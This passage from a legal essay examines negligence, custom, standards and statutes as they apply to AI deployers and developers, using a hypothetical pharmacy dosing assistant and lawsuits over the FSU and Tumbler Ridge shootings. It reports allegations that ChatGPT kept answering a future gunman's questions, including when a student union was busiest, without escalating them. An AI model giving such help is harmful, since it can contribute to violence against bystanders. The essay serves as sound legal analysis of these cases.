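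While the repair is under way, the chain should immediately stop answering questions about children's doses and send them to pharmacists. If 3% of the 1,000 answers it gives each week are dangerous, at an expected cost of $2,000 each, every week of delay costs $60,000 in injuries. Sending all the questions to pharmacists gives up $8,000 worth of service a week. The chain can then take whatever time it needs to test the repair.

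The two companies would divide the work as follows.

| Task | Pharmacy chain | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Checks dosing answers in its own transcripts | Looks for faults and misuse across its customers |
| Reports | Collects complaints and passes on those that point to the model | Compares reports from all its customers |
| Suspension | Switches off some questions or the whole assistant | Withdraws a faulty version |
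| Repair | Changes instructions, documents and filters | Retrains the model or restores an older version |
| Warning | Contacts patients who received dangerous answers | Notifies every business that uses the affected version |

Htin accepts that developers cannot monitor everything their customers do with a model, and notes that evidence of failures may be in a deployer's own logs or covered by a confidentiality agreement. The chain's contract, for example, may forbid the developer from reading the medical questions that the chain's customers ask. The developer would then learn of dosing errors only if the chain reported them, so it should give its customers a simple way to report errors, and the chain should use it. Some statutes also require firms to report serious incidents to a regulator.

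### Seeing a dangerous conversation

If the chain reads a transcript in which its own assistant recommended a dangerous dose to a patient, it clearly has to act, because it helped to create the danger and can remove it with a phone call. A company's duty to strangers is less clear when a conversation suggests that the user is dangerous. Lawsuits over suicide and delusion raise a related question about users who may harm themselves.

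On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of them, sued OpenAI in May 2026. According to Joshi's *Complaint* (2026), the accused student had talked to ChatGPT for months about his loneliness, guns and earlier school shootings. He asked how many deaths it would take to make national news. He also asked when the student union was busiest, and ChatGPT answered that it was weekday lunchtimes, starting at 11:30. The shooting began at about 11:57. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT never escalated the conversations for human review, and that anyone who had read them together would have realized he was planning to hurt people.

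An OpenAI spokesman denied wrongdoing when she filed the suit (Fortune, 2026). The company has moved to dismiss it, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The parties also dispute whether the First Amendment protects the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The motion still appeared to be pending in early December 2026. A survivor has filed a separate suit (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

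OpenAI's argument about warning has solid support in the common law. In general, nobody has a legal duty to protect a stranger from a third person, so a bystander who overhears a threat need not act. Courts make exceptions for some relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

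Joshi also alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman, so her claim does not depend entirely on an exception of that kind. The general rule protects people who merely fail to intervene, and it offers less protection to a company whose own product explained how to use the guns and when the building would be full. OpenAI's better arguments here are about foreseeability and causation. Thousands of students might innocently ask when their union is busy, and the gunman could have found out by going there at lunchtime.

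Whether OpenAI should have known depends on what reasonable monitoring would have revealed in April 2025. Most of the questions looked harmless on their own, and the case for alarm depends on reading them together. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2026 account that some risks become clear only from a pattern within a long conversation or across several, and said it had improved ChatGPT's ability to recognize such patterns. But it wrote this a year after the shooting, so Joshi would still have to show that a reasonable company could have recognized them earlier.

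In the suits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, by contrast, OpenAI's staff had reviewed the shooter's account before the attack. An 18-year-old killed eight people there in February 2026. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025. After a human review, the company banned the account but did not tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". The shooter opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attack.

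The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, as McIntyre (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. British Columbia, which is also suing, alleges that the company's leaders rejected the recommendation, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. If these allegations are true, OpenAI will find it much harder to argue that it could not have foreseen violence, though it may still persuade the court that it had no legal duty to act. One plaintiff relies on the rule for therapists, arguing that ChatGPT played a similar role for the shooter. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

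OpenAI had earlier asked the California court to dismiss the cases so that British Columbia's courts could hear them, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. In the most recent ruling, on December 3, the judge refused to keep the chat logs sealed, apart from narrow redactions, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She did not decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn.

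O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible "several months ago", and that the company would report the same account if it were discovered today. If the change came before the shooting, the plaintiffs can ask why nobody applied the new criteria to recently banned accounts. A search limited to bans for violence would have covered far fewer accounts than OpenAI's ordinary monitoring does.

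### Privacy and false alarms

A broad duty to report suspicious users would have serious drawbacks. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning a serious attack. A classifier that flags 90 of the attackers and one in a thousand innocent users would raise about 500,000 false alarms. Even if human reviewers recognized all 90 attackers and dismissed 99% of the false alarms, the company would still report about 5,000 innocent people to the police.

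Some of the people reported to the police would be novelists, worried parents or teenagers making a bad joke. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), which discusses a law requiring companies to report serious threats, warns that a police visit can startle someone and escalate into serious harm. It recommends that experts screen cases first, but concedes that such a law might not resolve a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was not clearly imminent. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) prefers that companies disclose more about how they handle such cases rather than report more users. Privacy also matters to people in distress, who may stop asking for help if they expect the police to come. For that reason, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a policy of not referring self-harm cases to the police.

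These drawbacks are a strong argument against requiring a company to call the police about every alarming conversation. They are a much weaker argument against having people review the worst ones, and weaker still against making the model stop helping. An innocent user preoccupied with school shootings would have lost very little if ChatGPT had refused to discuss the student union's busiest hours. Joshi's best argument is therefore that ChatGPT kept answering. The case for a duty to call the police is strongest when trained reviewers have already read the conversations and judged the threat credible, as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege.

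### The limits of a human reviewer

A company may try to show that it took care by pointing to an employee who checks the model's work. Htin argues that having such an employee proves little, because people trust automation too readily and stop paying attention when it usually works.

The 2016 robot experiment that Htin cites supports this, though less strongly than Htin's summary suggests. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a room, and only half of them saw it navigate badly. The researchers then released artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 followed the robot's directions to an unfamiliar exit instead of leaving the way they had come in. The obstructed route comes from a small follow-up trial in which the robot pointed to a dark room, and most participants still did not leave by the way they knew.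 These were untrained people in a sudden emergency, whereas a pharmacist reads a transcript at a desk. The experiment is good evidence that people can defer to a machine they have just seen fail, but it does not show how often a pharmacist would miss a wrong dose.

Htin's examples from transport are closer to ordinary supervision. Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 crashed in 2021, killing 62 people. Before the crash, the automatic throttle malfunctioned and the pilots did not check the engine instruments for several minutes. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and Uber settled with the victim's family. Htin calls a person in this position a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a system that no human could have supervised reliably.

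The pharmacy chain's reviewers would also be tempted to stop paying attention. With 400 dangerous answers among 10,400 flagged conversations, a pharmacist who approved everything without reading it would be right 96% of the time. Htin recommends what some legal scholars call *friction*, which means making the reviewer do some work before accepting the machine's answer. A judge, for example, might have to record her own reasoning before seeing a computer's risk score. The chain could show its pharmacists the customer's question, ask them for the right dose, and only then reveal the assistant's answer. Htin would also train reviewers on examples of the system failing. If the pharmacists miss half of the wrong doses that the chain plants among their transcripts, the chain should assume they also miss half of the real ones.

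Software can watch more conversations than people can, but it also needs checking. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) reports that outside testers found gaps in the company's internal monitoring that year, and that the company extended it.

Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find. If the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are right, OpenAI's reviewers recognized the danger, and people above them decided not to call the police. A pharmacist who notices three wrong doses for children on a Friday evening should not have to wait until Monday for a manager's approval to stop the assistant from answering questions about children's doses.

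## How far industry practice sets the legal standard

Negligence law has no general rule about how many dosing questions the pharmacy chain must test, how many transcripts it must read, or who must be able to switch the assistant off after hours. Where no statute settles these questions, both sides in a lawsuit look at *custom*, meaning what firms in an industry usually do. A patient can use it to show that a precaution was well known and practical. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) cites *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), in which New York's highest court held that jurors could consider the widespread use of shatterproof glass in shower doors when deciding whether the defendant had taken reasonable care. The chain can also use custom to show that it tested its assistant as thoroughly as its competitors tested theirs.

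A practice can become a legal benchmark in this way without legislation. Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated the medical use of X-rays in 1895, and by 1897 courts were admitting X-ray pictures as evidence, although doctors objected that jurors would make too much of them. Surgeons were then advised to take an X-ray in every unusually difficult case, even if mainly to protect themselves in court, and X-rays soon became standard practice. Something similar could happen with dosing assistants if a few patients win by showing that a rival chain tests for kidney errors, because lawyers and insurers would then tell every other chain to do the same.

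### Tugs without radios

Following industry practice is not a complete defense. The leading case is Judge Hand's 1932 opinion in *The T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928, two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were each towing three barges of coal from Norfolk, Virginia, toward New York. Around midnight on March 8, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. The wind rose to a gale the next morning, and the last barge in each tow leaked and sank off New Jersey.

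On March 8 the weather bureau's 10 a.m. radio forecast mentioned increasing winds, and its 10 p.m. forecast warned that they would become "fresh to strong". According to the full opinion in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)*, four other tows put in at the breakwater that afternoon, at least three of them after their masters had received the morning forecast or something like it. The only radios on the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were private sets that the tugs' owner neither supplied nor checked, and they did not work. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had received a report like the evening one. The plaintiffs could show what working radios would have achieved, because other masters had taken shelter after an even weaker warning.

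The tugs' owner could point out that only one line supplied its tugs with radios, while the others left the matter to their crews. Hand accepted that common practice is usually prudent. But he wrote that an industry cannot set its own test, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A suitable radio was cheap, reasonably reliable if maintained, and a great protection to the barges. The court held the tugs liable for half the loss of the barges, which were themselves unseaworthy.

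Hand did not have to find a whole industry careless to decide the case, though lawyers often cite it to show that one can be. In the passage that Whitney reprints in *The T.J. Hooper*, he adds that there was "no custom at all" about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not. He reasoned that when some firms have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right and the others too slack. Later courts have adopted the broader principle that a whole industry can be careless. A 2023 decision by a federal court in Wisconsin, one of the rulings that Go Syfert lists, repeats that even formal industry standards do not settle whether a defendant was negligent.

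Suppose nine of ten pharmacy chains launch dosing assistants without testing for kidney-related errors, while the tenth spends $30,000 on grading answers to 750 kidney questions. The nine cannot defend themselves by saying that most chains skipped the test, because the tenth has shown that it was available and affordable. If none of the ten had run it, an injured patient could still win by showing that the $30,000 cost was small compared with the injuries the test would have prevented, but she would have no competitor's example to support her case.

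### Doctors and AI developers

In medicine, custom has traditionally counted for much more. A doctor meets the standard of care by using the skill and care that members of the profession in good standing ordinarily use, and a patient usually needs another doctor to testify about what that is. A doctor who follows a recognized minority school of thought is not careless just because the majority disagrees. Courts have occasionally found doctors negligent even when they followed customary practice. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a court in Washington State held two eye specialists negligent for not testing a patient under forty for glaucoma, although specialists did not routinely test patients that young.

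Choi suggests that this *customary care* standard may suit AI developers better than ordinary reasonable care. Jurors have no shared sense of how to build a model, and practices differ between firms and change quickly. People have tried for decades to define reasonable software development, but they have split into rival camps, with little evidence that any camp's methods are safer. Under customary care, experts would have to testify in open court about what developers actually do, and a developer would still be liable for practices that everybody recognizes as unacceptable. Choi would like somebody to compile a list of these unacceptable practices, as the Federal Trade Commission and the Center for Internet Security have begun to do for cybersecurity. Another legal scholar, Chinmayi Sharma, would turn AI engineering into a profession by requiring licenses and having engineers write their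 own technical standards and police one another.

Both proposals assume that AI developers have, or could soon have, the kind of knowledge that makes a profession's customs worth following. At present, developers agree on too little for that. Choi notes that, according to NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, there is no consensus on reliable ways to measure AI risks. Choi is still fairly hopeful, because commercial developers form a small community and use similar techniques. But developers who train models in similar ways may still disagree about how to tell whether a model is safe, and negligence cases will mostly be about that question.

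Choi could answer that the law defers to doctors because they disagree. But rival schools of medicine have treated many patients, and a doctor who practices badly can lose her license as well as a lawsuit. AI engineers face no such professional discipline, so Hurwitz and Lu think courts may be less willing to presume that what AI companies do is reasonable. If every laboratory counted as its own school of thought, a developer could hardly ever be found careless, and a few competitors would set their own legal test, which Hand refused to allow. Sharma's plan has the advantage of creating a profession before courts defer to it, but its licensing exam would need an agreed body of knowledge about safety.

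The pharmacy chain does employ members of an established profession. Pharmacists have settled knowledge about how kidney disease changes a dose, so a court can ask what a competent pharmacist would have checked before letting a machine answer such questions, even if AI engineers have not agreed among themselves.

### What 107 cases show about written standards

Many industries write their practices down. To find out how courts treat these written practices, Hurwitz and Lu searched Westlaw, a legal database, for opinions in which phrases such as "industry standard" appeared near words such as "liability". They reviewed the results by hand and kept 107 cases that discussed standards in a relevant way, including disputes about ladders, forklifts and bicycle helmets.

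In these cases, complying with a standard was almost never a complete defense, and violating one was rarely enough by itself for the plaintiff to win. In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* (2022), a federal court in Georgia let jurors consider international standards as one factor, but would not let them be told that a violation was automatically a breach. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a suit over a crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, the judge let the company cite an engineering standard that classed the system as requiring constant supervision, but the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million. The main exceptions arise when a legislature has given compliance a special effect, as Michigan did for drugs, or when federal law displaces the claim.

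The survey has limits, most of which Hurwitz and Lu acknowledge. It covers only a sample of reported opinions, from states whose law differs, and most suits that settle leave no opinion. Hurwitz also had ChatGPT look for patterns in the case summaries and write a first draft of the analysis, then revised that draft. At least one error remains, in a footnote that merges two of the cases. A lawyer should therefore check each case before citing it. The main finding is safer to rely on because it agrees with *The T.J. Hooper* and with the Supreme Court's decision about Phenergan's label.

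A standard seldom decides a case, so its effect depends on how a party uses it. Hurwitz and Lu draw several questions from the cases, and the first is what the party wants the standard to prove. It may be evidence that a precaution was reasonable, that a danger was known, or that a company's advertising was false. In one case, a court let an expert testify that a company had promoted its compliance with a standard without testing for it. The kind of claim also matters. A manufacturer in Pennsylvania cannot use compliance to defend a product's design in a strict liability case, because the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023) that such evidence shifts attention from the product to the manufacturer's conduct, which is the issue in a negligence case.

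Courts also ask who wrote the standard and for whom. The *Bhoodai* court trusted international standards partly because of the process that produces them, whereas a Wisconsin case raised doubts about whether a standards committee was representative enough. In *Almonte v. Averna* (2015), a federal judge in New York would not let an expert assess a manufacturer under workplace safety rules written for employers, but accepted the expert's analysis under an engineering society's standard.

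The date of a standard matters because people can misuse hindsight. The Mississippi Supreme Court held in *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002) that a standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. But in *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let the plaintiffs use a later standard to show that a more stable design had been feasible. If a standards body publishes a test for dosing assistants in 2028, a patient injured in 2026 could use it to show that such a test was possible, but would need other evidence that the chain should have thought of it.

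### Frameworks, certificates and safety policies

Standards usually follow accidents. Trains had been crashing for decades before the railroads' standards for couplers and brakes became federal law. AI standards have been written before most of the accidents have happened, so they reflect less of the experience that makes a custom valuable. The documents a court is likely to see also differ considerably in what they can prove.

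| Document | Who wrote it, and for whom | What it can help prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | A US agency, as voluntary guidance for organizations that build or use AI | A careful firm would have looked for risks and recorded its decisions | Which tests to run and what result is good enough |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | International standards bodies, for organizations that want a certified management system | The firm had an orderly process | Whether the process tested this model well |
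| System card | The developer, about its own model | What the developer knew at release | How the model behaves with a deployer's instructions |
| Red-team report | The firm's own testers or hired outsiders, about one configuration | Which attacks the testers tried and what they found | Later versions and attacks nobody tried |
| Company safety policy | The developer, for its own staff | Which precautions the developer considered necessary | Whether the staff took them |

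The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 cover how an organization manages risk. Choi points out that the NIST framework lists principles such as safety, fairness and explainability but leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to human judgment. A firm can therefore follow the framework sincerely and still test its models poorly.

Suppose the pharmacy chain has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a risk committee, and a register of dangers with a named manager for each. The manager responsible for "incorrect medical information" has tested 400 general questions, none of them about kidney disease. The certificate gives the injured patient's jury little reason to think that the chain took care over her kind of question. A smaller chain that had no certificate but had tested 750 well-chosen kidney questions would have a better defense. Records from an orderly process still have some value in court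 because they show who knew what and when, but they may also show that the committee discussed kidney patients and chose not to test for them to save money.

System cards and red-team reports bear more directly on the question a court has to answer, because they describe tests of an actual model. But the developer usually writes them, and for its own purposes. Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to trust such documents less than standards that engineers have used and refined for years.

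Developers have also published policies on how they will handle the most severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve that existed in December 2025, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. All twelve describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine specify when the company will test its models, but only seven commit it to testing that brings out a model's full capabilities. A plaintiff could compare those seven companies to the one line that put radios on its tugs, and the other five could not easily claim that nobody had thought of such testing.

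That comparison is imperfect because the tug line actually supplied its radios, whereas a policy is only a statement of what a company intends to do. A plaintiff would also need evidence of what the seven do in practice. The policies are also of little use to the kidney patient, because they mostly cover dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research, and they were written for developers, not pharmacies.

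### When a firm breaks its own rules

According to Hurwitz and Lu, courts treat a firm's internal policies as relevant but not decisive, and a firm's departure from its own safety practice can be evidence of negligence when it increases the risk. Suppose the pharmacy chain's policy requires 2,000 graded kidney questions before a launch, and the chain launches after 1,000 because the advertising has already started. The patient's lawyer will tell the jury that the chain knew what was necessary and ignored it.

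Breaking its own policy is evidence that the chain was negligent, but does not prove it. The chain asked a thousand kidney questions without getting a dangerous answer, more than the 750 it needed for its pass mark of one in 250, so a jury could still find that it took reasonable care. A competitor that exactly follows a policy of asking fifty questions has a much weaker defense.

Plaintiffs sometimes argue that a company took on a new legal duty by adopting a policy. Courts usually require more than the policy, such as proof that somebody relied on it or that the company's conduct made the danger worse. In 2017 a federal court in Kansas rejected such a claim against the seed company Syngenta, which had allegedly undertaken to follow an industry policy. The plaintiffs had suffered only financial losses.

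### What the jury is allowed to hear

Few jurors can judge without help whether 750 test questions are enough, so each side will call experts. In federal court, the judge first decides whether the jury may hear them. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the judge examines whether an expert's method is reliable and properly applied to the facts. Rule 403 also lets the judge exclude evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its probative value. An official-looking standard can mislead jurors who mistake it for the law.

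Hurwitz and Lu were surprised by how often arguments about standards depended on these rules of evidence. In *Milanowicz v. Raymond* (2001), a federal judge in New Jersey excluded an expert who had listed the relevant standards but never applied them. Other judges have admitted experts who cited no standard and left the opposing lawyer to challenge the omission. When no standard covered the equipment in a Missouri case, the court let an expert rely on an equivalent one. Experts on AI will often lack a standard that covers the system they are assessing.

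The patient's expert should therefore ask the same version of the assistant several hundred kidney questions, count the dangerous answers, and explain why a competent tester would have asked those questions before the launch. This would be much more persuasive than only asserting that the chain violated the NIST framework. Likewise, if the chain's expert relies on the ISO certificate, that expert should be ready to explain what the certified process did about kidney patients.

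### Whether voluntary standards already bind

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force. They read *The T.J. Hooper* as putting reasonable practice above common practice, and they cite NIST's generative AI companion to its main framework, which suggests that firms prepare a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risks. NIST is a respected agency that consulted widely, and leading AI companies told the White House in 2023 that they would work toward shared safety standards, with NIST's framework as an example. Kierans and colleagues conclude that a developer without such a plan has breached its duty of care and would be liable for the resulting damage. Based on public evidence, they thought many companies had no such plan.

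The facts had changed by the end of 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Only Cohere's had neither. The tugboat case also doesn't fully support the legal argument. Hand required radios because they were cheap and would have brought the tugs a warning in time, not because a respected body had recommended them. A recommendation from NIST is good evidence that a precaution is feasible and that informed people consider it worthwhile, but a court still has to weigh its cost against the harm it prevents.

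Kierans and colleagues concede in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary standards are "not automatically binding". Their view is close to that of Hurwitz and Lu, who expect AI standards to reach juries mainly as evidence and through experts. Hurwitz and Lu's survey is the better guide to what courts will do because it rests on 107 cases, while *Catastrophic Liability* relies mainly on one. Still, a company that publicly endorsed a precaution and then omitted it will struggle to argue in court that the precaution was impractical. Even then, the kidney patient could rely on the lack of a halt plan only if she showed that a reasonable plan would have taken the assistant offline before she asked her question.

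## Laws that write testing into the duty

A legislature can settle in advance some of what a jury would otherwise decide from custom and expert testimony. Imagine a state law that forbids a pharmacy to launch a dosing assistant before asking it 1,000 questions about kidney disease. Its effect on the injured patient's lawsuit would depend on its other provisions, and lawyers distinguish four possibilities:

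- *Defining the duty*: the law itself fixes the care a pharmacy owes, and may give injured patients a right to sue over it.
- *Negligence per se*: a chain that broke the law counts as negligent, and the jury does not ask separately whether its conduct was reasonable.
- *A presumption of care*: the court assumes that a chain that asked the 1,000 questions was careful, unless the patient proves otherwise.
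- *A bar*: the patient's claim fails even if the chain was careless. A *safe harbor* does this for defendants who followed a specified practice. *Preemption* does it when federal law displaces state law.

A law can also leave private lawsuits alone. Several of the best-known American AI statutes only let a state's attorney general seek penalties.

### When breaking a statute is negligence

The classic American case on negligence per se is *Martin v. Herzog* (1920). A man driving a buggy at night without the lights required by New York statute died in a collision with a car. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that leaving off the lights without an excuse was "negligence in itself", so jurors could not treat it as a harmless lapse. Some states treat a violation only as evidence of negligence. California presumes negligence but lets the defendant rebut the presumption by showing that it acted as a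 reasonable person trying to obey the law would have.

The statute must also aim to prevent the kind of harm that happened, and to protect people like the plaintiff. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner carried sheep without the pens that a government order required, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. Their owner lost because the order was meant to stop animals from spreading disease. The kidney patient would meet this test under the imaginary law, which exists to prevent overdoses. She would still have to prove causation by showing that 1,000 questions would probably have exposed the error.

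Negligence per se applies only when a statute specifies fairly exactly what people must do. If a law requires pharmacies to use reasonable care when they test an AI assistant, a jury must decide what was reasonable before it can find a violation, so an injured patient gains nothing from the doctrine.

### Why obeying a statute is usually not enough

Suppose the chain asks its 1,000 questions, gets twelve dangerous answers and launches anyway. It has obeyed the law, which required it only to ask the questions. But under the general American rule, recorded in the 1965 *Restatement*, a firm that complies with a statute can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have done more. Legislators write statutes for the ordinary case, often as a compromise, and before anyone knows what a particular firm will discover. The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to the label on Phenergan.

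Under federal law, meeting a vehicle safety standard "does not exempt" a carmaker from liability at common law. Congress can change this rule by changing a few words. *Amendment Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida* proposed to reverse the wording so that compliance would protect the carmaker. Its stated purpose is to stop lawsuits from replacing the federal standards.

Even the existing wording does not preserve every claim. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a woman injured in a crash argued that her 1987 car should have had a driver's airbag. Federal regulators were phasing in airbags and had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint in the meantime. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that her claim conflicted with that policy and could not proceed. If a federal agency ever lets AI developers choose among several kinds of safety test, a developer could argue that a jury may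 not penalize its choice.

### Laws for the largest developers

California's SB 1047 would have applied to developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required them to test whether a model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and to "take reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks of such harm. A court judging that care would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with other developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The bill called these factors "relevant but not conclusive".

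SB 1047 would therefore have defined a duty largely in terms of testing while leaving the final judgment to a court. Only public officials could have enforced it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. The pharmacy example supports his point, since a wrong dose is dangerous whatever the model cost to train. But a model that helps someone make a biological weapon is dangerous in almost any setting, and SB 1047 mainly addressed dangers of that kind.

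Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. SB 53 does not require reasonable care. Developers choose their own thresholds and tests, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation if they don't follow them. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that California gave up safety and liability provisions to get the law passed.

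The version of New York's RAISE Act described in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) would have required written safety protocols before deployment, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. AI Law Tracker lists the act's effective date as January 1, 2027.

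Neither law helps the kidney patient much, even against the developer. Both concern disasters, and SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will cause more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A court would probably reject the patient's claim of negligence per se for the same reason the sheep owner lost. People injured in a catastrophe would have a better argument if the developer had broken its own published framework. The developer would reply that the legislature allowed only the attorney general to enforce the law.

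### Reporting incidents to the government

These laws also make part of monitoring a legal duty. Under SB 53, a developer has fifteen days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, the same period that drug companies have to report unlisted side effects. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within twenty-four hours. New York requires its reports within seventy-two hours.

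Developers must report critical safety incidents, such as stolen model weights or a loss of control that injures someone. A double dose from a pharmacy's website doesn't qualify, so the pharmacy chain could collect fifty complaints about kidney patients without having to tell either state's AI regulators. California also exempts developers' incident reports from its public records law, so an injured person would normally have to get the facts from the developer during a lawsuit.

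### Colorado and Texas

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers and deployers of certain high-risk systems to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, which means unlawful differences in how a system treats people. In cases brought by the attorney general, a deployer that ran a risk management program, assessed the system's effects and gave the required notices would have had a rebuttable presumption that it had taken that care.

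Colorado repealed the act before it took effect, replacing it with SB 26-189 on May 14, 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the new law narrower and gives January 1, 2027 as the compliance deadline. The new law concerns automated decisions about people, so it probably does not apply to an assistant that explains how much medicine to take. Its enforcement is also uncertain, since Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the state had suspended enforcement after the AI company xAI sued over the earlier act.

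The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, mainly forbids people to build or deploy AI for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully. A defendant escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through testing, including red-teaming, or through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework. Lawyers often describe the act as a safe harbor for firms that follow NIST's framework, but following the framework doesn't protect a firm unless it also discovers the violation itself.

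The Texas protection applies when the state's attorney general, who has almost exclusive power to enforce the act, brings a case under it. The act gives private people no right to sue, and it does not shield a company from a patient's ordinary negligence claim. A Texas pharmacy chain facing such a claim could use its compliance with the NIST framework as evidence of reasonable care, but the jury could still find it negligent.

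Since 2018, an Ohio safe harbor has given businesses a defense to private tort suits claiming that poor security led to a data breach. To qualify, a business must have a cybersecurity program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's. A legislature could use the same structure to protect careful AI deployers from their customers' lawsuits.

### One defense removed

California's AB 316 does cover the pharmacy chain, because it applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Since January 2026, it has barred the defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". It creates no duty to test and does not make any conduct negligent. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that someone else was partly at fault.

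The chain therefore cannot argue that the assistant chose the double dose on its own, but it can still argue that no reasonable test would have caught the error.

### Testing duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates uses as well as large models. Providers of *high-risk* systems must test them before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to their purpose. In the pharmacy's case, that would mean setting a pass mark before the test, such as at most one dangerous answer in 250. Software that helps patients decide on a dose would probably count as a medical device, and many such devices are high-risk under the act.

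The act can treat a business that puts an AI system into service under its own name as the system's *provider*, even if the business rents the underlying model from a developer. A European pharmacy chain might therefore owe the testing duties, while the AI company would owe separate duties for its general-purpose model. If that model is powerful enough to pose *systemic risk*, the company must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, and report serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk when training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Those for high-risk medical devices were due to apply in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year, partly because the technical standards were late.

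Those standards matter because of Article 40. If a provider follows a *harmonized standard*, regulators presume that its system meets the AI Act requirements the standard covers. A harmonized standard is one that a European standards body has written at the Commission's request and the EU has listed in its *Official Journal*. Following a standard on record-keeping would therefore not create a presumption about accuracy, and it would not decide a patient's claim for compensation.

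That claim would rest on national negligence law or on the Product Liability Directive, which does not require proof of carelessness. National law can give the AI Act an effect much like negligence per se. Germany's civil code makes people liable for culpably violating a law intended to protect others. The act does not settle whether each of its testing duties counts as such a law, so German courts will have to decide.

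### Proposals in Congress

No federal statute yet sets a general standard of care for AI companies. The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose text Representative Lori Trahan's office has published. Sponsors from both parties introduced it on July 23, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow, so details of the July text may change.

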